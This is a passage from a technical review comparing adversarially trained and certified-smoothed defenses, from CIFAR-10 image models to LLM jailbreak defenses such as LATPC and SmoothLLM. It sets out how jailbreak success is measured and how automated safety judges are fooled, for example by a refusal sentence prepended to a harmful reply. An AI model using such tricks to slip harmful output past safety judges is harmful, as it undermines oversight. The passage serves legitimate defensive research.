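Nandy and colleagues found a partial fix that requires no further training. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale values using averages stored during training. Noise shifts the values, so the stored averages no longer match them. The researchers recomputed the averages on noisy images and then smoothed the network. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, with σ = 0.5 throughout.

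| Network | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD training, smoothed directly | 24.0% |
| PGD training, averages recomputed | 45.6% |
| Noise training | 40.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 47.7% |

Recomputing the averages almost doubled certified accuracy without changing any of the learned weights. The lower figure therefore reflected the network's poor tolerance of noise, and is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could fool it without noise.

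Nandy and colleagues' system takes its answer from the original PGD-trained network and its certificate from the adapted, smoothed one. They present the method as a way to get strong attack results and certificates from the same classifier, which isn't quite right. An attack within the certified radius could still change the original network's answer. To use the certificate, the system would have to return the smoothed model's answer, and the attack results for the original network would no longer apply.

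Their best certified results use Auto-Noise, which picks one of eight noise levels for each image and raised the average certified radius from 0.72 to 1.10. But the Gaussian certificate requires the same noise level for the original image and every altered version. If the system chooses again after an attack, the noise level may change, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

### The closest test on large language models

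As of December 2026, nobody seems to have tested a PGD-trained large language model and a certified smoothed version of the same model against the same attacks. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It compares its own method, LATPC, with eight other defenses, including SmoothLLM, under five kinds of jailbreak.

LATPC trains against changes to the model's internal values, but it doesn't search for them with PGD:

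1. Run the model on pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and average the difference between their internal values at each layer.
2. Keep only the dimensions where this difference is most consistent.
3. Subtract the difference from the internal values of a harmful request, so that the request looks harmless to later layers.
4. Train the model to refuse anyway.

A separate correction, applied when the model is in use, reduces refusals of harmless requests that look harmful. Yi and colleagues report a better balance of safety and usefulness than the existing defenses. They also note that SmoothLLM's results depend heavily on its settings and the type of attack.

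This is some evidence that adversarial training is a better practical defense than smoothing, but it doesn't compare the two guarantees. LATPC's attack is a fixed subtraction rather than a search for the worst case, and SmoothLLM has no certificate for individual prompts. The correction step also makes it harder to attribute the result to the training.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would train or smooth copies of one base model and give every copy the same task. Safety detection is probably the best choice, because both PGD training and smoothing can target a detector's yes-or-no verdict.

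The attacker should have the same perturbation set in every test. Li and colleagues found that SAFER, a defense that relies on a list of synonyms, kept 46.6% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler when it used the attacker's list and 31.8% when it had to use a different one. SAFER's certificate covers only swaps from its own list, so the lower figure doesn't show that the certificate failed.

Radii in different units aren't comparable either. Huang and colleagues instead compare text certificates by counting the texts each one covers. On a set of satirical news articles, CERT-ED covered up to 10^10 times as many texts as RanMASK at the same certified accuracy. This measure doesn't help with embedding shifts, because the balls used to train chatbots usually contain only one real text, the original.

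The models being compared must also have the same clean accuracy or, for chatbots, answer the same share of ordinary requests well. The most robust models that Fu and Wang trained often lost much of their usefulness. Researchers could vary the strength of each defense and compare the versions that are equally useful.

Every test that scores generated replies needs the same judge, and that judge has to be checked against human labels. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, first scored replies by looking for standard refusal phrases. Attacks seemed to succeed 16.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 40.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. When a language model judged the content instead, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. Much of the gap for Llama-3.1-8B arose because the phrase list used straight apostrophes and missed refusals with curly ones, so at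 least 49 of the model's 250 replies were wrongly counted as successful attacks.

Language-model judges also make mistakes. Gao (2026) found in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that a dedicated safety classifier caught about 97% of harmful replies, while three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. Adding a refusal sentence to the start of a harmful reply changed the chat models' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases. This could easily favor adversarially trained models, which often learn to open with a fixed refusal.

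In a human audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges did no better than chance, on average, on the unusual replies that attacks produce. It did not examine how defenses such as adversarial training change a model's replies, so a comparison that uses the same judge for every model may still be unfair.

The attacks must also account for the defense's randomness. Against a smoothed model, the attacker should average over many noise samples and have access to scores as well as votes. Against a PGD-trained model, the equivalent is many restarts and several loss functions. An equal limit on queries can favor the randomized model, because the attacker may have to repeat each query to get a reliable signal.

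The test also needs a rule for whether an attack must fool the model every time or only once in repeated tries. When Moon and colleagues ran texts that had fooled RSMI through the model again, it classified most of them correctly, so most of those attacks would count as successful only under the second rule.

A results table should list certified accuracy and accuracy under attack in separate columns. The certified column should be blank for a PGD-trained model without a verifier, because a zero would suggest that someone had tried to certify it and failed. If a smoothed model's accuracy under attack is lower than its certified accuracy for the same inputs and perturbation set, by more than the stated error rate allows, some of its certificates must be false.
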